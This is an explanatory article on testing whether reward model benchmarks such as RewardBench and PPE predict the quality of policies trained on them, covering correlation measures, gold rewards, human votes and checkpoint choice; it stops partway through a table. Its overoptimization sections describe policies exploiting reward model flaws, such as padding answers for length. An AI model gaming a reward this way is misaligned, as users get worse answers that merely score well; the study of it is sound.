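# How to test whether a reward model metric predicts the quality of the policy trained on it

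## What does it mean to validate a reward model metric?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of AI assistants use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they like better. The reward model learns from many such choices. Developers then use its scores to train the policy, the language model that will talk to users. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this technique, RLHF for short, in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

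A team that follows this recipe often has several candidate reward models and has to pick one. Training a policy on each takes a lot of compute, so most teams compare the candidates offline, on a benchmark such as RewardBench, a public collection of prompts with better and worse responses. The score is a metric, a number that describes a reward model and can be computed without training a policy. The reward model with the best score does not always produce the best policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap". A validation study, or meta-evaluation, measures how closely a metric tracks policy quality.

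### From preference pairs to a reward model

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, a) for the score of response a to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers a to b is then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable.

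Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Random guessing scores 50%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this definition to one preferred response and several rejected ones, where the reward model is counted as correct only if it scores the preferred response above all the others. The newer RewardBench 2 uses this form with four candidates, as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) describes. Random guessing scores 25% there, so a 70% score isn't comparable to 70% on pairs.

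Shang and colleagues object that accuracy counts every wrong ranking alike. They analyse mathematically how a policy changes as training raises its expected reward. An error on a response that the starting policy almost never writes has a negligible effect. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even speed up learning, because the policy might otherwise get stuck on that response for a long time. Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, but they also ran experiments with three families of language models. Versions of accuracy that weight errors by how much harm they do typically correlated better with the trained policy's performance than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

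### From a reward model to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. The starting policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains the policy by sampling responses, scoring them, and shifting the policy towards those that scored better than expected, in steps small enough to keep training stable. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) works similarly but uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt as the expected score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that DPO (direct preference optimization) avoids an explicit reward model by training the policy directly on preference pairs. A reward model can still be used to create those pairs by ranking sampled responses.

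### Overoptimization

Training a policy against a reward model can eventually lower the policy's true quality even as the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human, and its score, the gold reward, counted as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. From those labels the team trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a policy against them with best-of-n and with PPO. The gold reward rose at first and later declined. To describe the curve they used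 the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting one. With d for its square root, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gain and β the later loss. The team fitted the best-of-n form on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at up to n = 60,000, where it held. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

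Under these curves, the ranking of two fixed reward models can depend on how heavily the policy is optimized, which makes a metric awkward to validate. Take two invented reward models under best-of-n, P with α = 1.0 and β = 0.2, and Q with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. At d = 1, which corresponds to n of about 6, P leads by 0.80 to 0.70. At d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400, Q leads by 1.38 to 1.25. A metric that ranks P first is therefore right about light optimization but wrong about heavy optimization.

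Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that the decline occurs because the optimized policy drifts to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were better in every training pair, so the reward model may go on rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. A benchmark of pairs collected in advance may contain few responses like those the policy drifts to, so a reward model can do well on it and still reward a policy for worse responses. Independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold reward would not produce the decline. It would make the highest-scoring responses worse than they looked, but a higher score would still mean a better response on average.

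The same paper includes an early analysis similar to a validation study. Gao and colleagues plotted each reward model's error on held-out pairs against the gold reward it achieved at n = 1,000. They found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They warn that results from their synthetic setting might not carry over to human judgement, for instance because reward models correlate with one another.

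*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They concluded that the gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons would therefore raise the maximum gain by only about 29%, and optimizing further after reaching that maximum risks making the policy worse.

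### The validation study as a procedure

In outline a validation study is short:

1. Choose K reward models.
2. Compute the metric m_k for each reward model k, for example its pairwise accuracy.
3. Obtain a policy from each reward model through the same pipeline, meaning the same starting policy, prompts, algorithm, hyperparameters and evaluation.
4. Measure the downstream outcome y_k, the quality of policy k, for example its win rate against a fixed opponent.
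5. Relate the K values of m to the K values of y, usually with a correlation coefficient.

*R-Align* (2026), for instance, correlates two benchmark scores of its reward models with the average performance of the policies trained on them.

The number from step 5 estimates the association between metric and outcome over a population of reward models, given one pipeline. The team wants to apply the metric to reward models that were not in the study, so the estimate has to concern the population and not only the models tested. It is tied to one pipeline because the same reward model can produce policies of different quality in different pipelines. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists the algorithm, the data, the quality of value estimation and the sampling procedure among the factors that obscure the effect of a reward. In a theoretical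 analysis, Shang and colleagues similarly find that the same scoring error can be harmless for one starting policy and harmful for another.

The sample size of the study is K, even if the benchmark has thousands of prompts. More prompts only make each accuracy more precise. If a reward model gets 80% of 2,000 pairs right, the standard error of that figure is 0.9 percentage points, and ten times as many pairs would reduce it to 0.3. But a plot of outcome against accuracy would still have only K data points, and adding another requires training at least one more policy.

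### Three correlation coefficients

Studies usually report one of three coefficients, each ranging from −1 to 1. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines them.

Pearson's r measures how closely the dots lie to a straight line. With m̄ and ȳ for the two means,

r = Σ(m_k − m̄)(y_k − ȳ) / √[Σ(m_k − m̄)² · Σ(y_k − ȳ)²]

Spearman's ρ ignores the values and compares ranks. If there are no ties and d_k is now the difference between the two ranks of reward model k,

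ρ = 1 − 6Σd_k² / [K(K² − 1)]

Kendall's τ goes through all pairs of reward models and asks whether metric and outcome put them in the same order. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Here are five invented reward models. The last two columns show the win rates after two of the policies exchange results.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) | C and D exchanged | D and E exchanged |
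|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| B | 75 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| D | 85 | 52 | 50 | 64 |
| E | 90 | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| Pearson | | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Spearman | | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For the original win rates, the means are 80 and 50. The numerator of Pearson's formula is 60 + 50 + 0 + 10 + 140 = 260 and the denominator is √(250 × 336) = 289.8, so Pearson's r is 0.90. Only A and B are out of order, each by one rank, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Nine of the ten pairs agree and one does not, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

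Exchanging C and D changes two win rates by two points each. Pearson's r barely changes, while Kendall's τ drops by 0.20. But if each win rate comes from 500 judgements, its standard error is about 2.2 points, so the exchange could be noise. Exchanging D and E lowers the rank coefficients by the same amount, but Pearson's r falls to 0.69 because those two win rates are twelve points apart. The second exchange is the harmful one for a team that will simply take the reward model with the highest accuracy, because the team would end up with a policy at 52% when 64% was available.

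Five reward models are also few enough that a high correlation could arise by chance. If accuracy were unrelated to win rate, all 120 orderings of the win rates would be equally likely, and five of them would give a Spearman coefficient of at least 0.90.

Some evidence suggests that Pearson's r is steadier than the rank coefficients when there are few points. Gao, Hu and colleagues randomly split test inputs into halves and, on each half, ranked 32 automatic metrics for generated text by their correlation with human ratings. Their datasets had between 5 and 16 text-generating systems. When they averaged over inputs first, so that each system contributed a single point, the rankings from the two halves agreed at 0.70 if the metrics were ranked using Pearson's r, but only at about 0.49 using either rank coefficient. However, one outlying system can distort Pearson's r, as Mathur and colleagues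 found for machine translation in 2020.

### Agreement on items and agreement on systems

A validation study tests whether reward models with better scores on a metric lead to better policies. It works at the system level, where the unit is one reward model. Pairwise accuracy measures agreement between a reward model and the people who labelled the pairs, but at the item level, where the unit is one pair of responses, so a high accuracy doesn't validate the metric. Suppose five reward models have accuracies between 88% and 90%. Each agrees with people on most pairs, but the small differences between them may not predict which one trains the best policy. By contrast, the accuracies of five mediocre reward models, spread between 55% and 65%, could rank the resulting policies perfectly.

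The distinction comes from research on evaluation metrics for generated text, such as the automatic scores that rate machine translations. Researchers in that field have for years averaged over inputs and correlated the averages of competing systems, and they too have few systems and many inputs. In a validation study, the reward model takes the place of the translation system. Unlike in translation, however, the benchmark pairs usually don't use the same prompts as the policy evaluation, so no downstream outcome corresponds to a single benchmark pair and the comparison must be made at the system level.

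In the position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that researchers working on reward models and on evaluation metrics face the same problem and should share their methods. Both groups build models that score text, and both need to know whether to trust the scores. In Gehrmann's citation analysis, references from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the papers cited. Gehrmann also tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on the hard translation pairs of a multilingual version of RewardBench. It scored 86% on English to Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, but 59% on Chinese to English, against 77%. The case for borrowing ready-made metrics is therefore mixed, while the case for borrowing meta-evaluation methods is better.

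Gehrmann notes that a metric's item-level and system-level performance can differ, and that the test should match the use. Training with DPO depends on comparing two individual responses, whereas RewardBench 2 reports overall accuracy at finding the best response and leaves out calibration, that is, whether the size of a score difference means anything. Gehrmann considers such accuracy closer to a system-level assessment, which is debatable because it averages many item-level results. Gehrmann suggests that neglecting item-level detail and calibration could help explain why benchmark scores correlate poorly with the quality of trained policies. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it, since its two experiments score existing texts and train no policies.

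## Which downstream outcome should the metric be checked against?

A validation study shows only that a metric predicts the outcome the study measured. Researchers have measured policy quality using gold reward model scores, public votes, a language model's judgments, average scores on capability benchmarks, and the quality of the responses that best-of-n selects. The same training runs can rank differently depending on which of these outcomes is used and which checkpoint is evaluated.

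### Gold reward

A gold reward takes little enough compute that a team can measure it at every checkpoint and see where quality starts to fall. However, a gold model only approximates human judgment. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the reward models under test because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and the difference in size imitates that gap. But a larger gold model can still share errors with the models under test. If the gold model and a candidate both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers earns a high gold reward, and researchers will wrongly conclude that the candidate is good.

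In mathematics, researchers can test the gold reward because the answers can be checked. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) plots the gold reward alongside the share of problems the policy solves on the first attempt, under both best-of-n and PPO. If the gold reward keeps rising while the share of solved problems falls, the gold reward is no longer a usable outcome.

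### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used gold rewards to test whether accuracy predicts policy quality. They pooled about 112,000 preference pairs from public datasets and made ten versions of the training set, each with a different share of its preference labels flipped. They trained one reward model on each version, starting each time from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as its proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs.

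Wen and colleagues measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's response pairs, using the gold model to determine which response was better. They evaluated the policies on the same 2,733 prompts. Each policy came from the same Llama model, through either best-of-n with n = 1,280 or PPO. PPO's KL penalty deducts more from the reward as the policy moves further from its starting point. They set it to zero, so the policy could move away without any deduction.

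Ideally the outcome would compare each policy with the best one possible at the same distance from the start, but nobody knows that policy. Wen and colleagues replaced it with the policy trained on the gold model itself, using identical hyperparameters. Their outcome is the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = [J(π_proxy) − J(π_0)] / [J(π_gold) − J(π_0)]

J is the average gold reward of a policy's responses, π_0 is the starting policy, and the other two policies are those optimized against the proxy and the gold model. If the starting policy averages 1.0, the gold-trained policy 3.0 and the proxy-trained policy 2.5, the ratio is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75, so proxy training gave three quarters of the gain that gold training did. Wen and colleagues call this ratio "policy regret", but higher is better, so a useful metric should correlate positively with it. Dividing by the gold-trained gain makes results comparable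 across gold models with different score scales, but it also makes the ratio sensitive to measurement error when that gain is small. With a gain of 0.1 instead of 2.0, an error of 0.05 in the numerator would shift the ratio by 0.5.

Accuracy predicted the outcome moderately well, and better for best-of-n than for PPO:

| Accuracy against NDR | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.752 | 0.640 |
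| Spearman | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The last row shows how well accuracy works for choosing which proxy to train a policy on, which is the choice a team actually makes. For each gold model, Wen and colleagues took the most accurate proxy and ranked its policy against those from the other proxies. They then averaged the reciprocals of these ranks. The result would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always gave the best policy and 0.5 if it always gave the second best. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies with quite different ratios.

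In an appendix, Wen and colleagues vary the KL penalty while keeping the same reward models. The Spearman correlation was 0.484 at a penalty of zero, 0.501 at 0.01, 0.669 at 0.05 and 0.627 at 0.10. Over the same settings the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 to 0.375, so a moderate penalty made accuracy better at ordering the policies overall but worse at finding the best one. The main experiment also used a penalty of zero but gave a correlation of 0.610, not 0.484, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the two figures come from separate training runs, random variation in training alone changed the correlation by 0.13.

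The most useful test pairs also depended on the outcome. Accuracy was most predictive of best-of-n results when the better response in each pair came from the middle of the gold ranking and the worse one from lower down. It was most predictive of PPO results when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO optimizes the policy further, so mistakes in ranking very good responses matter more.

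They then tested the effect of using different prompts for the benchmark and the policy evaluation. GPT-4o rewrote a growing share of the benchmark prompts, either rephrasing them or replacing them with new ones of the same category. Under best-of-n, rephrasing weakened the correlation less than replacement did, but under PPO the Spearman correlation weakened steadily as the share grew. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.610 with the mathematics outcome under best-of-n but only at 0.145 under PPO, where accuracy on each of the other four categories predicted that outcome better. Matching the metric to the subject of the evaluation therefore doesn't guarantee a good prediction once the policy has trained on a mixture of subjects.

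Using more responses per prompt slightly strengthened the correlation between accuracy and the outcome. With five responses per prompt, which give ten pairs to compare, the correlation was 0.656 for best-of-n and 0.671 for PPO, compared with 0.635 and 0.642 with two responses. When the total number of responses was fixed, using more responses per prompt generally helped more than using more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When the number of human comparisons was fixed, more responses per prompt still helped under best-of-n but made no significant difference under PPO.

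### When accuracy would be enough

Wen and colleagues also worked out what the relation would look like if a proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Let s be the share of a policy's proxy reward that is real, in the sense that it also appears in the gold reward. Then s is the variance of the gold reward divided by the variance of the proxy score. They computed its relation to accuracy numerically, but a standard result for correlated normal variables gives it exactly:

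accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

If accuracy determined how much of the proxy reward is real, with 75% accuracy meaning that half of it is and 90% accuracy meaning that about 90% of it is, then two reward models with equal accuracy would be equally good to optimize.

Some best-of-n results were outliers from this curve. The severity of overoptimization also depended on the gold model. The gold reward hardly fell during optimization when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped. If a study uses only one gold model, that choice can therefore determine whether it finds overoptimization.

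### Why 90 pairs are not 90 observations

The 90 pairs come from ten reward models and, for each method, ten policies. Each pair is counted in both directions, and each model appears in many pairs, so these are not 90 independent observations.

Values repeat in the metric as well as the outcome. If A agrees with B on 80% of pairs, then B agrees with A on 80%, so the 90 accuracies contain at most 45 different values. Each policy is used 18 times, nine as the proxy-trained policy in the numerator and nine as the gold-trained policy in the denominator. One unlucky PPO run therefore affects a fifth of the points. Because these points share the same error, it doesn't cancel out over the 90 points as independent errors would tend to.

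The error margins that Wen and colleagues report for some results show only how much the correlation depends on the test set, because they come from drawing the test responses 64 times while keeping the same ten reward models. To see how much the result depends on the reward models, an analyst can remove one model and all 18 pairs that include it, recompute the correlation, and repeat this for each of the ten. Removing one pair at a time would make the result look much more certain than it is.

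### Human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured human preferences directly instead of approximating them with a gold reward. They built a benchmark called PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) and validated it with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one.

Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them all with each reward model. For each reward model, they used the highest-scoring response to a prompt as the preferred one and a response at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for every reward model. They then trained the Llama model by DPO on each of the nine resulting datasets.

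Frick and colleagues put the nine policies and three unaltered Llama models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users cast 12,190 votes, which the researchers converted into Arena Scores with the Bradley-Terry model. A 400-point lead in Arena Score corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The accuracy column shows how often each reward model agreed with voters on PPE's 16,038 separately collected pairs, ties excluded.

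| Source of training preferences | Accuracy (%) | Arena Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (starting policy) | | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
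| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The best of the nine policies leads the worst by 44 points, so it would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons between them. Four of the nine scored slightly below the policy they started from, though the differences were within the noise. These four reward models therefore brought no measurable gain, which would not have been visible without the starting policy in the comparison.

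Frick and colleagues' main result is a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between PPE and downstream performance, but they compared many metrics and don't say which one produced it. The correlation between overall accuracy and the Arena Scores in the table is about 0.71. Among the nine reward models, a higher RewardBench score tended to go with a worse policy. However, all nine had been picked partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the comparison covers little of that benchmark's range.

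Frick and colleagues caution that their result holds for one base model and one training algorithm. They used DPO offline, so the 16 responses came from the starting policy, and the reward model never scored anything the policy wrote as it changed. They note that PPO may run into more overoptimization or place different demands on a reward model, and that metrics designed to detect overoptimization may be irrelevant under DPO but useful for riskier algorithms. Their design also used only the order of the 16 scores. A reward model that gets the order right but badly exaggerates some differences would do well in this study but could still harm PPO training, because PPO uses the size of the scores.

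Voters tend to favor long and heavily formatted answers. A trivial scorer in PPE based on length agreed with voters on 59.8% of pairs, more often than three of the nine reward models did. Frick and colleagues therefore recomputed the Arena Scores with length and formatting as extra variables in the Bradley-Terry model. The top policy's lead over the starting policy shrank from 38 points to 32, and the correlation between overall accuracy and Arena Score fell from about 0.71 to 0.66. The conclusion holds in this case, but a reward model that strongly favors length could get its whole advantage from the voters' bias.

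### Language models as judges

Many studies use a language model judge instead of human voters because it can compare thousands of responses in an afternoon. In a supplementary check, Wen and colleagues used public reward models to pick the best of 32 responses from a Llama 3 model, then had GPT-4o grade the selected responses on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. RewardBench accuracy correlated positively with the grades, though reward models with similar accuracy again led to different grades.

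In PPE's data, GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, agreed with human voters on 68% of single pairs, but when its verdicts were used to rank 20 chat models, the Spearman correlation with the voters' ranking was 0.96. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the PPE team suggests that accuracy may matter more for training and rank correlation more for evaluating models. A validation study uses its judge to evaluate models, so rank correlation may be the more relevant measure. However, the 0.96 correlation doesn't show that the judge can order policies a few points apart, because the 20 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, while the policies in a validation study usually share a starting point and differ much less.

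Judges share the voters' bias towards length and may exaggerate it. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter response, GPT-4o's agreement with them dropped from 68% to 53%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* notes that reward models pick up the same bias, and that evaluations which correct for length have become widespread as a result. Judges may also favour policies whose reward models learned from the judge's own model family. Nectar, one of the public datasets in Wen and colleagues' training mix, contains rankings by GPT-4. If a GPT-4-family judge favours policies trained with such reward models, the metric would seem to predict quality when it only predicts similarity to that family's preferences.

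### Capability benchmarks

Tests with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass unit tests, do not depend on either kind of taste, but they do not measure tone, clarity or whether an answer suits the person who asked. Averaging several tests hides trade-offs, since a reward model that improves mathematics and damages instruction following can have the same average as one that changes nothing.

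Correctness and human preference are different outcomes to check a metric against. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preference pairs correlated better with the trained policies' Arena Scores than accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones. InternLM2-20B-Reward was better at picking the best of 32 responses on five verifiable benchmarks than every other reward model in the table except Athene-RM-70B, but voters rated the policy trained on it slightly below the starting policy. A coding team might still want this reward model, because the Arena Scores measure voters' preferences rather than correctness.

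### Best-of-n in place of training

Because best-of-n needs no training, all reward models can choose from the same stored responses. Differences between them do not depend on the luck of a training run, and each additional reward model costs only the scoring. The drawback is that best-of-n can't produce a response that the starting policy would not write. Its distance from the starting policy is also limited:

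KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 32 this formula gives 2.5, and for n = 1,280 it gives 6.2. Each further unit requires about 2.7 times as many responses, so heavy optimization soon requires too many to be practical. Frick and colleagues consider 32 responses enough to imitate the shift that PPO produces. That may hold when a KL penalty keeps PPO close to its starting policy, but it is doubtful for PPO without a penalty, which Wen and colleagues used in their main experiment.

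That experiment is also the clearest evidence that best-of-n makes a metric look more predictive than it is. It used the same reward models and gold rewards for both methods, and accuracy still predicted the best-of-n outcome better. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also checked their benchmark against both methods.

PPE's published data allow a rougher comparison between selection and training. They include how often each of the nine reward models picks a correct answer from 32 responses, and the Arena Score of the policy trained on it with DPO. When the first measure is averaged over the four language models that wrote the responses, its Pearson correlation with the second is about 0.45. Without Athene-RM-70B, which is best on both measures, the correlation is practically zero. The measures differ both in what they test (correctness or popularity) and in how the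 reward model is used (selection or training), so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible for the weak correlation. It does show that a reward model's good results in selection on one kind of task aren't evidence that training on it will produce a good policy for another.

### Where on the training curve to measure

Each checkpoint in a training run is a different policy, so even after choosing the outcome, we still have to choose which checkpoint to measure. That choice can reverse a result. As an invented example, suppose two reward models, U and V, follow Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve for PPO, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. U has α = 1.0 and β = 0.5, and V has α = 0.7 and β = 0.27.

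| Measuring point | Gain with U | Gain with V |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance, d = 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Best checkpoint | 1.36 (at d = 2.7) | 1.33 (at d = 4.9) |
| Final checkpoint, d = 7 | 0.19 | 1.22 |

The policy trained with U is clearly better early in training, but the one trained with V is much better by the end. The two are almost equally good at their best checkpoints, so reporting only those checkpoints would suggest that the choice of reward model hardly matters. It would also hide the fact that training too long with U ruins the policy.

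In PPE, Frick and colleagues recorded both the highest score a reward model reached with any number of responses up to 32 and its score at 32. They point out that the highest score is largely insensitive to overoptimization. On responses by Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Athene-RM-8B have nearly equal highest scores (0.565 and 0.560), but at 32 responses InternLM2 scores 0.462 and Athene 0.531. Athene is therefore the better choice for anyone using best-of-32.

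Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also tends to overstate the policy's quality, because random error helps determine which checkpoint scores highest. If a policy's quality never changed and each of ten checkpoints were scored with 500 judgements, the best score would still average about 3.4 points too high, because the largest of ten independent errors is on average about 1.5 times the standard error of 2.2 points. The bias is smaller for a policy whose quality peaks sharply, since only one or two of its checkpoints are likely to score highest. To avoid the bias, a team can pick the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure the outcome on another.

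The quality of the final checkpoint is a suitable outcome for a team that trains for a set number of steps and ships the result. It includes any damage from overoptimization, but it mixes how well the reward model scores responses with how fast it moves the policy. Two policies trained for the same number of steps can end up at different distances from the initial policy. This can happen even with the same KL penalty, because doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty. Unless the training code rescales rewards, a reward model with a wider range of scores tends to move the policy further.

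Measuring at a fixed distance from the starting policy removes this difference, and it suits comparisons of how well reward models guide a policy at a given strength of optimization. However, if the chosen distance is short, the measurement misses the advantage of a reward model that stays reliable farther from the start. The same distance also brings different gains under best-of-n and PPO, as the different shapes of their curves show, so the comparison works only within one method. Units also need checking, because Wen and colleagues used base-2 logarithms, which make their distances about a fifth longer than those computed with natural logarithms.

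### Overoptimization as the outcome

Accuracy seems to miss overoptimization, so a study could make overoptimization the outcome and look for benchmarks that predict it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes a common measure of its degree, which is the gap between the scores from the reward model used in training and a separate reference model.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to benchmark design in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. In an earlier mathematics study, the same group had found that comparing one correct solution with many wrong ones made a benchmark more reliable, and that RewardBench correlated only weakly with the results of optimized policies. In the 2025 study, they found that benchmarks that tracked overoptimization extremely closely correlated less well with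 certain kinds of downstream performance. They therefore recommend using the degree of overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the end goal.

A reward model can show less overoptimization and still produce a worse policy. Suppose that training on one reward model raises its own score by 2.0 and the gold reward by 1.6, while training on another raises its own score by 0.5 and the gold reward by 0.4. The gap between the two gains is 0.4 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, so the second looks four times better by this measure, although its policy improved only a quarter as much. The ratio of the gains doesn't help, because the gold reward rises by 80% as much as the model's own score in both cases. A metric that perfectly predicted either the gap or the ratio would fail to identify the better policy. A team choosing a reward model should use the gold reward or the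 votes as the outcome, and the gap as a second measurement to help explain a poor result.

### Fixing the outcome before the runs start

A team that chooses among five kinds of outcome and three measuring points after seeing the results has 15 chances to find a good correlation. It should write down the following before the first run.

1. Name one primary outcome, the one that would decide whether the policy ships. For a chat assistant this means human votes or a judge already tested against votes on policies of similar quality. For a mathematics model it means solved problems. Report other outcomes as secondary, whatever they show.
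2. Use the training method for which the metric is meant to help choose a reward model. Best-of-n is the right outcome if the product will use best-of-n. Otherwise treat it as a preliminary result until some trained policies confirm it.
3. Keep the gold model or judge apart from the candidates. It should not share a base model or a source of labels with some of them and not with others. With a gold reward, repeat the analysis with a second gold model.
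4. State the measuring point as a number of steps or a KL distance, and put all reward models on the same score scale before setting a KL penalty. Save checkpoints along the way and publish the whole curve. If the best checkpoint is the outcome, choose it on separate prompts and report the final one beside it.
5. Measure the starting policy in the same way as the trained ones.
6. Decide whether to correct for length and formatting.
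7. Decide how to count a run that fails. Wen and colleagues found that a KL penalty of 0.5 could make training collapse. If collapses happen more often with some reward models than with others, dropping the failed runs would hide exactly the difference that the study is meant to detect.

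## Which reward models should be in the sample?

The correlation between a metric and policy quality depends on which reward models a study includes. If some are too bad to deploy, or if the sample mixes groups that behave differently in training, the correlation can be high even though the metric is a poor guide for choosing among the candidates a team really has. RewardBench 2 is an unusually good test case because it reports individual scores for all 17 reward models used to train its policies. The correlation between benchmark score and policy quality ranges from 0.88 to −0.94, depending on which of the 17 an analyst keeps.

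### The two RewardBench 2 experiments

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are real user queries that no earlier benchmark had used. A reward model's overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores.

In the first experiment, Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select the best of the same 16 responses to every prompt. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They graded the selected responses on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual recall. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average grade of its selected responses was 0.87.

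In the second experiment, they trained the same Tulu model with PPO separately with each of 17 reward models. For each reward model, they recorded the policy's average score on nine tests at the best intermediate checkpoint across several hyperparameter settings. They included only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because using a different one is complicated. All 17 therefore descend from one pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

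Malik and colleagues call twelve of the 17 reward models "on-policy". These started from a Tulu model, and their training data included the Tulu preference dataset, which also supplied the prompts for PPO. The team deliberately made three of the twelve bad by training them on flipped preference labels. Of the other five, three started from Meta's own chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the team trained two only on Skywork, a different preference dataset.

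| No. | Base model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu RL | Skywork + Tulu | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu SFT | Skywork + Tulu | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu RL | Skywork + Tulu | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
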